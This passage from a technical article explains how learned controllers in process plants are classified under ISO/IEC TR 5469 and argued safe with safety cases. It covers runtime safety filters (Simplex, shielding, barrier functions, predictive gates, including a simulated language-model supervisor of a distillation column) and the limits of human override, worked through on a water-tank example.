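| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the shutdown program |
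| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | An AI tool writes a diagnostic program that only reports faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated network forecasts next year's water sales |

Most learned controllers would fall under level C, for which the report gives a similar example, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A controller could count as level D only if its owner had separated it from the safety function well enough that it could not affect that function.

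The second part of the classification divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. No sufficient methods are known yet for Class III. A single system can contain more than one class. For example, the libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

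The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the report, includes a table that combines levels and classes. At levels A1 to C, the table allows learning only during development, so a level C controller could not keep learning in service as the Trane system did. It also gives no route to approval for Class III technology at any of these levels. Read strictly, this would rule out many neural-network controllers that already run behind ordinary protection. But the table is only an example, and the report's notes describe level C as covering AI whose failure is not critical to an acceptable risk.

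The report allows engineers to move a learned model down to Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. The tank policy with two ReLU units would probably qualify, because an engineer can read its formula. A large network probably would not, but a proof of its most important properties could be one of the additional methods for Class II.

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 does not describe feedback controllers properly. He reads the report as treating an AI system as a source of knowledge that a conventional program consults, for example to obtain a prediction. A controller, by contrast, issues commands that change the measurements it receives next. The objection has some merit, because a small error in one prediction can matter little, while the same error in a loop builds up over time. However, it does not show that the report's levels and classes are useless for controllers,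 and Ladkin acknowledges that the report mentions prediction only as an example.

ISO and IEC are developing TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. Part 3, which contains examples of application, is still a committee draft. Voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The committee still has to deal with the comments before it can publish the document.

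### Safety cases

A developer who cannot follow the usual route can present a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. TR 5469 suggests this format for the overall argument that an AI system is acceptable. A safety case can combine pieces of evidence that would each be too weak alone, such as a proof about the network, simulated emergencies and a year of clean operation.

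In 2021 the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building such arguments. Its six stages cover scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For the tank, the scoping stage would set the limit that the controller may trigger the shutdown at most once a year. The second stage would turn this limit into requirements for the network, such as keeping its output within 0.2 m³ per minute of 1.6 − h at every level in the safe set.

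In the data stage, the developers must argue that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. This would expose a mistake in the tank policy's training, which covered a narrower range of demand than customers can create. In the learning stage, the developers justify their choice of model and training method. They then verify the finished network with a proof or with tests not used in training. The deployment stage covers the network's connection to the plant and the monitoring of assumptions, such as those about the pump's condition.

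AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning has no such answers, so developers would have to justify the simulator and the reward instead. For instance, they would have to argue that a simulated pump wears as the real one does.

A safety case can be wrong even when its reasoning is valid, because its assumptions may be false. An independent reviewer therefore needs to look for ways the argument could be wrong, as well as check that each step follows from the last. IEC 61511 already requires an independent assessment of a safety instrumented system before start-up and at intervals during its life.

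Retraining is easier to manage if the case provides for it from the start. TR 5469 suggests a "model change protocol", a plan that lists the expected changes and how to handle them. The tank's protocol might require engineers to retrain the network when the hourly prediction error passes 0.5 cm, repeat the barrier proof, and return to the PI loop if the proof fails. The owner could then reuse most of the argument for each new network, but not the old network's record of clean operation.

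## Safety filters and backup controllers

Retraining would be easier to approve if the tank's safety did not depend on the network. An engineer can arrange this by putting a simpler program, called a safety filter, between the network and the valve. The filter checks every action the network proposes and changes any that could lead to an overflow or an empty tank. The engineer then has to prove only that the filter works.

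Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the check happens while the equipment runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the unproved controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. A collision-avoidance system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

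The filter does not depend on how the pilot or the network reaches a decision, so its proof gets no harder as the network grows, and the owner does not have to repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that a filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller behind it.

### Which states allow recovery

A filter has to act before the process leaves the safe set, sometimes well before. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The filter therefore works with the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which some controller can keep the process inside the safe set for all time. (Terms vary. Hobbs and colleagues call this smaller set the safe set, and call the states that meet the designer's limits the constraint set.)

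On the tank, the two sets have been the same so far, because the inlet can shut immediately at 1.8 m and can deliver more than the maximum demand at 0.2 m. They differ if the valve is slow and can change the inflow by at most 0.5 m³ per minute each minute. If the inlet is fully open at 1.6 m and customers stop drawing water, even the fastest closing lets in another 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m³ over the next three minutes. This raises the level to 1.90 m, above the 1.8 m limit. When this valve is fully open, the tank can recover only from levels up to 1.5 m.

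### The Simplex architecture

The simplest kind of filter switches to a trusted controller. Engineers originally proposed this design, the Simplex architecture, for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines the unproved controller with a simple backup controller and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. In a version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the monitor goes through these steps each time:

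1. Take the action that the unproved controller proposes.
2. Predict the next state with a model.
3. If that state is in a set where the backup can keep the process, let the action through.
4. Otherwise, send the backup's action instead.

From any state in the set, the backup's action keeps the process in the set, and the monitor lets through only actions that do the same. A process that starts in the set therefore stays there, whatever the network proposes.

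With the fast valve, the tank's backup could be the rule u = 1.6 − h, written as ordinary code. Suppose the network proposes an inflow of 1.4 when the water level is 1.70 m. With no demand, the level would rise to 1.84 m, so the monitor switches to the backup, which shuts the inlet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. It may perform worse than the network, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes. The tank's backup, for instance, does not account for the price of electricity.

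*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching rule as the hardest part to design, because the engineer has to separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones. The Darmstadt heating network had a crude form of Simplex. Its old rules took over only after the buffer's temperature had left the permitted range, so the switch could shorten a violation but not prevent one.

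Giving control back to the network is difficult too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in charge forever after a switch. But if the network regains control as soon as its proposal is safe, the two controllers may keep alternating. For example, if the network always proposes an inflow of 1.4 and demand is 0.6, the inflow jumps between 1.4 and zero almost every minute when the level is around 1.7 m, which wears out the valve.

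Engineers can reduce this chatter by keeping the backup in control until the process meets a release condition. If the tank's backup stayed active until the level fell below 1.2 m, the system would switch controllers about every ten minutes. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network during operation to make it safer.

### Shielding

A shield works out in advance which actions to permit in each state. If the tank's inlet had only five settings, from 0 to 2 m³ per minute in steps of 0.5, its shield would be a short table.

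| Level (m) | Permitted inflows (m³ per minute) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |
| 0.30 to 1.60 | All five |
| 1.65 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| 1.70 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 |
| 1.75 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1.80 | 0 |

Every permitted inflow keeps the level in the safe set for the next minute at any demand from 0 to 1. For a level between two rows, the shield uses the stricter of the two.

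*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for RL, and one of its examples is also a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, loses up to 1 litre a second, and gains 1 to 2 litres a second while its valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The program that builds the shield treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the worst possible flows, and finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

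A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or correct the action it chooses. Correction also works on a policy that has finished training. During training, a shield prevents the accidents that trial and error would cause. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded program was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. On the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.

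A policy that learns behind a shield may come to rely on it. If the shield replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, and the policy receives the reward for the safe one, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe ones. The owner must then keep the shield after training, and a mistake in the shield does more harm because the policy often proposes actions that the shield must correct. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main downside of shielding to be that it requires at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

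### Control barrier functions

A valve that can take any position has too many actions for a table. A filter based on a control barrier function calculates the safe action closest to the proposed one. The barrier function b(x) is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the tank's upper limit it can be the distance left to the limit, b(h) = 1.8 − h. At each step, the filter solves

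minimize (u − u_proposed)² subject to b(x′) ≥ (1 − α) · b(x)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that the process may use up in one step. A barrier certificate requires much the same of every state in advance, whereas the filter enforces the inequality only in the current state.

With α = 1, the tank may use up the whole distance in a minute. The filter has to allow for a demand of zero, so the inequality becomes 1.8 − h − 0.1u ≥ 0, or

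u ≤ (1.8 − h) / 0.1

At 1.75 m, the inflow can be at most 0.5. If the network proposes 1.4, this filter sends 0.5, whereas the Simplex backup would have shut the inlet. Setting α to 0.5 halves the limit to 0.25 and also slows the filling earlier. For the lower limit of 0.2 m the filter has to allow for a demand of 1.0, which gives

u ≥ 1.0 − (h − 0.2) / 0.1

With one valve, the filter cuts the command back to the nearest permitted value. With several valves, a solver finds the smallest combined change. Hobbs and colleagues find that these filters intervene gradually and avoid chatter, but need more computation than switching to a backup controller does.

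The guarantee also requires that a permitted action always exist. The slow valve breaks this condition, because the formula may require an inflow of 0.5 when the valve can only reduce it to 1.5. The engineer would need a barrier function that accounts for the valve's position as well as the level.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids that calculation by looking for a backup plan at every step. It accepts an action only if a simulation shows that the backup plan could then bring the process to a known safe state without breaking a limit on the way.

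Suppose the slow valve is letting in 1.5 m³ per minute, the level is 1.4 m, and the network proposes an inflow of 2.0. The barrier formula would allow this because 0.4 m of the tank is still empty. The predictive filter simulates one minute at 2.0, then the fastest possible closing, assuming no demand.

| Minute | Inflow (m³ per minute) | Level at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
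| 3 | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.90 |

The plan fails, so the filter rejects the action. If it searches for the nearest action with a working plan, it returns an inflow of 1.75, after which the level would peak at exactly 1.80 m.

The simulation has to cover only the recovery, so this method is usually practical for more complicated systems than computing an explicit recoverable set. If the plant changes, an engineer can update the simulation instead of computing a new set. But prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the plan, so a process that takes hours to recover needs a very accurate model.

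*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which even the backup controller can go without advance proof, because runtime checks replace it. If a filter of this kind cannot find a new plan that passes the checks, it follows the last one that did. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

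### Filters, interlocks and safety instrumented systems

All three can shut the tank's inlet, but they do different jobs.

| | Safety filter | Interlock | Safety instrumented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts when | A proposed action could lead out of the safe set | A fixed condition is true | A measurement crosses a threshold |
| Effect | Changes the action, and the process keeps running | Forces or blocks an action | Brings the process to a safe state |
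| Needs a process model while running | Yes | No | No |
| Sensors | Usually the controller's | Often the controller's | Its own |

A filter is normally part of the basic control system. If it reads the same gauge as the network, an analyst cannot count it as a layer of protection against a failure of that gauge. It can still make the safety instrumented system act less often, but its limit needs to be stricter than the shutdown limit. If the shutdown closes the inlet at 1.7 m, a filter that allows levels up to 1.8 m will often act too late to prevent a shutdown.

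An engineer could build the filter as a safety function, with separate sensors and a safety integrity level. Its code contains no learned part, so the usual rules for specification and review could apply. Aviation seems to have gone further in this direction than process plants. The standards body ASTM has published a standard, based on Simplex, for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

### When the assumptions are wrong

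Suppose the tank's level is 1.75 m but the gauge reads 0.1 m low. The barrier filter receives a reading of 1.65 m and allows an inflow of 1.5. If nobody draws water, the level reaches 1.90 m after one minute, which is outside the safe set even though the filter's calculation was correct.

A margin of 0.1 m restores safety. With the upper limit in its formula set to 1.7 m, the filter allows (1.7 − 1.65)/0.1 = 0.5, and the level stops at 1.80 m.

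A worn pump can also make the filter fail near the tank's lower limit. At 0.2 m with a demand of 1.0, the filter requires an inflow of at least 1.0. A pump that delivers 70% of its command supplies only 0.7, so the level falls to 0.17 m. The filter raises the required inflow as the level drops, but the tank settles at about 0.16 m, which is still too low. Setting the minimum level in the formula to 0.25 m would have held the tank at about 0.21 m.

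With a filter, safety no longer depends on the network working correctly, but it still depends on the gauge, the pump, the assumed range of demand and the filter's own code. Every guarantee in this field holds only if the model, the measurements and the actuators are within stated bounds, and the designer has to allow a margin for each bound. To allow for a gauge error of 0.1 m in either direction and a pump at 70%, the tank's filter would need limits of about 0.35 and 1.7 m. That takes away about a sixth of the tank's working range, which a controller could otherwise use to store water when electricity is cheap.

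Wide margins also cause needless interventions. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that, according to one pilot, a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

### Finding a safe set for a large plant

The recoverable set for a single water level can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic, but the methods for computing such sets generally do not scale to a whole plant. The sets they do find can be much smaller than the largest possible one, and the filter then blocks many actions that would have been safe.

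A predictive filter avoids computing the whole set, but each of its plans must still end in a safe state, such as a stopped car or a circling aircraft. Shutting the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but customers will eventually empty the tank, so the backup has to reopen the inlet at the right time. For a chemical plant, the obvious safe end state may be a full shutdown, and a filter with no other plan will be expensive if it intervenes often.

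Separate filters can also conflict. Suppose two tanks in a row are both at 1.8 m, with water flowing into the first and none being drawn from the second. Opening the valve between them overflows the second tank, and closing it overflows the first. A joint filter would have cut the inflow earlier, but it needs a model of both tanks. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off in aircraft. Separate filters are easier to verify individually, but one that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground may steer it into forbidden airspace.

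### A guard learned from data

Where nobody has a good model, a designer can try to learn the guard as well. Durkin and colleagues did this for their simulated polymer reactor. They trained a second network to estimate a cost c(s, a), the distance from the setpoints, for each state s and action a. Before an action takes effect, the program shifts it in the direction that lowers the estimated cost:

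corrected action = a − η · ∇c(s, a)

where ∇c is the slope of the cost with respect to the action and η sets the size of the correction. The network is convex in the action, which means that its cost surface has the shape of a bowl, so moving downhill cannot end in a false minimum.

They tested the correction on two policies trained on records of ordinary PI loops, one by imitating the loops and the other by implicit Q-learning. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is the total reward of the worst recorded run and 100 is that of the best.

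| Policy | Start-up | Change to the lower-density product | Change back | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved a poor policy but barely changed a good one. At start-up, it slightly lowered the good policy's average score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, which may matter more in a plant. An ordinary network estimated the cost more accurately than the convex network (average error 0.47 versus 2.20), but its corrections controlled the reactor less consistently.

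Durkin and colleagues call their method a safety layer, but it guarantees much less than the filters above. The layer has no explicit limits and no proof of safety, and it learned from the same records as the policy, so both may be wrong about the same unfamiliar conditions. The scores measure reward and do not count violations, so the experiment is good evidence that the method improves control but weak evidence that it is safe.

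### Language models as plant supervisors

A large language model can supervise a plant without being trained on that plant. A program describes the plant's state in text, and the model returns setpoints with an explanation. Few tests of this approach have been published. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a large test run entirely in simulation.

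The plant is a standard simulated distillation column with 40 stages. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes target purities for the top and bottom products. A model predictive controller (MPC) then adjusts the flows, so the language model only writes setpoints. In some runs, a predictive filter called a "gate" checks each proposal. It copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and tests the result against nine limits. If the copy breaks any limit, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted targets.

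Without the gate, the language model's contribution depended on the task. The figures below are 95th-percentile accumulated errors in purity.

| Task | MPC alone | Language model above the MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target purities from an unusual starting point | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Holding the target purities after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The model's advantage in the first row is less certain than it looks, because about 416 of its 800 runs on that task failed and the comparison did not include a nonlinear MPC or one that adjusts to the operating point. The disadvantage in the second row is better established, since a second language model also had about 1.7 to 2 times the MPC's error there. When Rosenthal replaced the MPC with PID loops, adding the language model made control worse than using the loops alone in all four disturbances tested.

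The gate helped most when the model pursued the wrong target. At one operating point the feed flow jumped by 20%, and in six of ten runs the model treated the disturbed purities as its new target and followed them as they got worse. The gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49, but it did not bring the column back to its specification within the hour. It had accepted each early step of the drift because that step looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the targets it later fell back on had already drifted. Adding one clarifying instruction to the model's prompt stopped the behaviour in all ten runs and cut the median error to 0.13 without the gate.

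Most of the gate's interventions, however, occurred because one limit was set exactly at the target. In 200 runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them for exceeding the maximum purity of the top product. That maximum was 0.99, which was also the target, so even an overshoot of less than 0.001 counted as a violation. At one operating point where the language model had behaved well, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first step, so none of the 50 runs could start. A tank with its setpoint at 1.8 m would have the same problem. Keeping the target slightly inside the limits avoids it.

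Of the 590 blocks, 318 replaced a proposal that departed from the specification with the specification itself, 221 changed nothing because the proposal already matched the specification, and 51 ended the run. At the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals in three of the five scenarios. The language model had almost no influence in those scenarios, and control was as good as it was without the gate, or better. When the feed fell by 20%, for example, the median error was 0.198 without the gate and 0.061 with it, but only 0.021 with the MPC alone.

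Rosenthal recommends keeping MPC for routine control and using a gated language model only when the plant needs new targets, but nobody has yet tested this combination on this column. In these experiments, the gate's prediction came from an exact copy of the process it was protecting. Accurate prediction would be harder on a real plant, where a worn pump or faulty gauge could make the process differ from the model.

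## Human override

A safety filter protects the tank only while its model and gauge are accurate, so owners usually also want a person who can overrule the learned controller. How much protection this adds depends on what the person has to do and how soon they must do it.

| Form of override | What the person does | On the tank | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | Accepts or rejects each action before it takes effect | Accepts a change of inflow from 0.6 to 0.8 | The valve stays where it is |
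| Supervision | Watches, and intervenes if something looks wrong | Takes over when the level passes 1.5 m | The controller carries on |
| Emergency stop | Presses a button that puts the equipment in a safe state | Shuts the inlet | The controller carries on |
| Return to manual running | Runs the process in place of the controller | Sets the inflow by hand | The valve stays where it is |

Requiring a person to approve each action, often called having a human in the loop, suits slow decisions. At Yokkaichi, where operators entered the controller's proposals themselves for six months, the valves needed adjusting about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The tank's controller acts every minute, so it would need 1,440 approvals a day, and few people would review them all with equal care.

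Requiring approval can also do harm, because it delays good actions. Suppose the operator has approved an inflow of 1.2 and the level is 1.2 m. Demand then falls to 0.4 and the controller proposes closing the valve, but the operator is on the phone. The level rises 8 cm a minute and leaves the safe set after seven and a half minutes. An owner can let a conventional control loop act when nobody answers, but safety then depends on that loop rather than on the approval.

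An emergency stop, like a filter's backup plan, must end in a safe state. If the inlet is shut while demand is 0.4, the tank level still falls from 1.0 to 0.2 m in 20 minutes. Stopping a continuous plant is also expensive, so an operator who only suspects a problem has a reason to wait.

### The argument for override

Override protects the plant only if the operator notices that something is wrong, understands it, still has time, has a means of acting, and then does better than the controller would have. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time once the earlier ones had been met, override would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For it to work 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

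The best-known criticism of this argument came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching for failures and taking over when they happen, and automation takes away the practice that makes people good at both.

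Her argument draws on earlier studies, many of them about pilots, but the paper has remained a standard reference. Almost 30 years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify which of the ironies persist.

### Noticing a fault

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, which nobody did at Buncefield.

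Feedback control can hide a failing pump or a faulty gauge. At a demand of 0.6, a PI loop keeps the tank at 1.0 m until the inlet pump delivers less than 30% of its command. Until then the operator sees a normal level, and the only sign of trouble is the rising pump command. By the time the level falls and the operator takes over, the pump has almost failed. Bainbridge recommends having the automatic system monitor its own variables for unusual movements, and designing it to fail obviously.

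### Understanding it, with and without AI advice

An operator who has been running a process by hand has a mental picture of it, including what it is likely to do next, which researchers call situation awareness. This takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has only been monitoring has to take over with much less situation awareness.

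Alarms can make it harder for an operator to override the controller. In an alarm flood, they arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. If an operator needs 20 seconds to read and judge each one, 30 alarms take ten minutes, and the operator may not reach the important one until the end.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested several kinds of help on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, in four groups of 21 to 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that prioritised alarms, the third had that system and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice. Everyone handled the same three faults. Two made a storage tank lose pressure and set off few alarms. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms, and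 participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field worker could fix the fault.

The AI program detected faults early, described their possible consequences and listed only the steps needed. On both pressure faults, people who had the program reacted and recovered significantly faster than those with on-screen procedures alone. During the alarm flood, when an operator would most need advice, they acknowledged more alarms but did not perform significantly better on any measure. The share of people who failed the task did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the three faults. Groups of 21 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

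Prioritising the alarms did more during the flood. Fewer people in the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than in the group with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034), and the prioritised group kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). About as many alarms went off in both groups, so the benefit probably came from how the system presented them. The result for time is stronger evidence than the result for temperature, which is weak by itself because the comparison involved 31 tests and chance alone would put one or two of them below 0.05.

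In one respect, these results probably overstate how well real operators would do. Each fault began 60 seconds after the start, so the participants were fresh and expected trouble, and none had already spent half a shift watching a controller run without problems.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues compared 47 people with and without AI advice on the same simulator. They report that the advice lowered perceived workload and improved situation awareness. The two teams overlap, and the participants may too, so the studies do not independently confirm each other. Abbas and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which 32 graduate students used a program that identifies the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The program cut their errors and decision time by 25% each.

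None of this shows that people would catch a learned controller's mistakes. Abbas and colleagues treated their program's suggestions as optimal, and participants who departed further from those suggestions tended to have worse outcomes. Overreliance does harm only when the advice is wrong, so an experiment on whether people override mistakes would have to include wrong advice.

### Seventy-five seconds

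Suppose the tank's inflow sticks at 2.0 m³ per minute while demand is 0.4 m³ per minute, so the level rises 0.16 m a minute. An alarm at 1.6 m gives the operator 75 seconds to hear it, find the right screen, rule out a faulty gauge and close the valve before the level passes 1.8 m and the tank leaves the safe set.

Bainbridge would leave a shutdown to the operator only if they have "several minutes" to work out what is happening. Seventy-five seconds is much less than that, and a five-minute margin would require the alarm to sound at 1.0 m, the tank's normal level. The designer can gain time in other ways, though.

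| Design | Rise per minute | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| Level alarm at 1.6 m | 16 cm | 75 seconds |
| The same alarm, with a valve that closes slowly | 16 cm | Under 8 seconds |
| The same alarm, with the inflow capped at 1.0 | 6 cm | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| An alarm at 1.0 m, because the inflow is wrong for the level | 16 cm | 5 minutes |
| The cap and the early alarm together | 6 cm | 13 minutes 20 seconds |

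The slow valve can change the inflow by only 0.5 each minute. Once the operator starts to close it, the level still rises by 0.18 m, so they have to start before the level passes 1.62 m. The early alarm compares the inflow with the level. Above 1.0 m the tank's policy should never command an inflow above 0.6, so an inflow of 2.0 is clearly wrong long before the tank is nearly full. This check works less well on a controller meant to fill the tank before a peak, because a high inflow at 1.2 m may be correct.

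### Means of acting

An operator who sees the fault in time may still be unable to correct it. If the network keeps commanding 2.0, the operator can fix the problem by switching to manual and closing the valve from the screen. But if the valve has jammed, someone has to walk to it or close another valve. In the alarm-flood task, too, only a field worker could repair the cooling system.

A computer failure may also disable the operators' screens. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the most important measurements directly to their own displays and leave only the detail to the computer. Operators could then still read a tank's level after the software crashed.

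### Whether the person does better

Operators at Yokkaichi asked whether they could stop the AI when it moved valves in unfamiliar ways. Stopping it would probably have gained nothing, since the product stayed within specification throughout the run. A learned controller can be useful because it finds moves that people don't make, but those moves look much like faults.

This problem is worse when faults are rare. Suppose the tank's controller misbehaves on one day in 1,000, and the operator always notices and takes over, but also takes over on one day in 100 because of a mistaken suspicion. About ten of every eleven interventions then replace a controller that was working. These do little harm if the operator runs the tank as well as the controller does, but a lot of harm if the operator runs it less well.

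Bainbridge thought a person could not check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. If the owner installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should count when the operator and the computer disagree. She cites research in which people readily left decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, suggesting that operators would override it most when they have the least time to think.

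Plants could check whether their overrides help. Control systems already record manual interventions, but according to Amazu and colleagues, companies rarely analyse the records.

### Losing the skill

Experienced operators move a process to a new setpoint smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge worries that an expert who has only monitored the process for years becomes inexperienced again. On the tank, such a person might correct too hard and too late, like a high-gain controller with delayed readings. The operator is also likely to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

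She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Yokkaichi may be approaching this point after more than four years of routine use of the learned controller. If it failed, operators would have to adjust its valves by hand, and recent hires may never have done so for long.

Operators sometimes resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

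### Running by hand for days

After a cyberattack or a large software failure, a plant may have to do without automation for much longer than one shift. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The blog post takes the figure from a report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, and does not make clear the year or exact wording of the SANS question. The institute's main survey for 2025 does not include the figure.

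Other SANS surveys report higher figures because they used less demanding criteria, which a plant could meet even if it could not keep operating for a third day. In a SANS survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run manually without SCADA or a DCS, while 39% could not or were unsure. In SANS's 2023 survey, 56% of organizations had an exercised, documented plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident.

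Operators may need to run a plant by hand for more than two days after an incident. Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), the report on the main SANS survey, covers 330 professionals, 22% of whom had experienced a security incident in the past year. About 56% of incidents, summing the report's categories, took two days or more to remedy after containment, and 19% took over a month. But only 40% of incidents disrupted operations, so most did not force anyone to run a plant by hand. Only a third of respondents tested or simulated recovery of their operational technology.

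Running a plant manually is hard to sustain because it takes so much work. If a plant has 200 loops and each needs adjusting once every 15 minutes, operators have to make an adjustment every 4.5 seconds, day and night.

These surveys describe a worse situation than the loss of a learned controller. If a neural network that writes setpoints fails, the PID loops below it still run, and operators only have to choose the setpoints. Losing a controller that moves the valves itself is more serious, unless the owner has kept a conventional loop ready to replace it.

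### Making override workable

A standby loop can itself cause an accident when it takes over. Suppose the learned policy holds the tank at 0.8 m with a demand of 0.8, while a PI loop with a target of 1.0 m waits in the background. Every minute the loop sees an error of 0.2 m and adds it to its sum, although it has no control of the valve. With an integral gain of 0.1, its command after an hour is

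0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 × (60 × 0.2) = 2.0

If an operator now switches to the loop, the inflow jumps from 0.8 to 2.0 and the level climbs to about 1.56 m. After a two-hour wait, the same switch would raise the level past 1.8 m in under nine minutes. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the standby loop follows the valve's actual position so that its first command is also 0.8. A manual control on the screen should likewise start from the valve's current position.

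Visible limits help the operator judge a command without understanding the network. The program that Abbas and colleagues tested combines a reinforcement-learning policy with a model built from expert knowledge. The policy suggests an exact value, and the expert model gives a range. If the value lies outside the range, the operator sees only the range. On the tank, the screen might show a range of 0.4 to 0.8 but not the policy's suggestion of 1.9.

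Evidence on explanations is thinner. Amazu and colleagues tested an AI program that described a fault's consequences and listed the recommended steps together, so nobody can tell how much the description contributed. Explanations also take time to read. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because people made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also argues that if operators have to follow a computer's reasoning, the computer must use methods they understand and work at their pace, even if another method would control the process better.

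An explanation is probably most useful when it includes a prediction that the operator can check. If the controller displays "Filling to 1.4 m by 07:00 for the morning peak" and the level is already 1.5 m at 06:30, the operator knows that something is wrong. A list of the inputs that most influenced the network gives the operator no such prediction to check.

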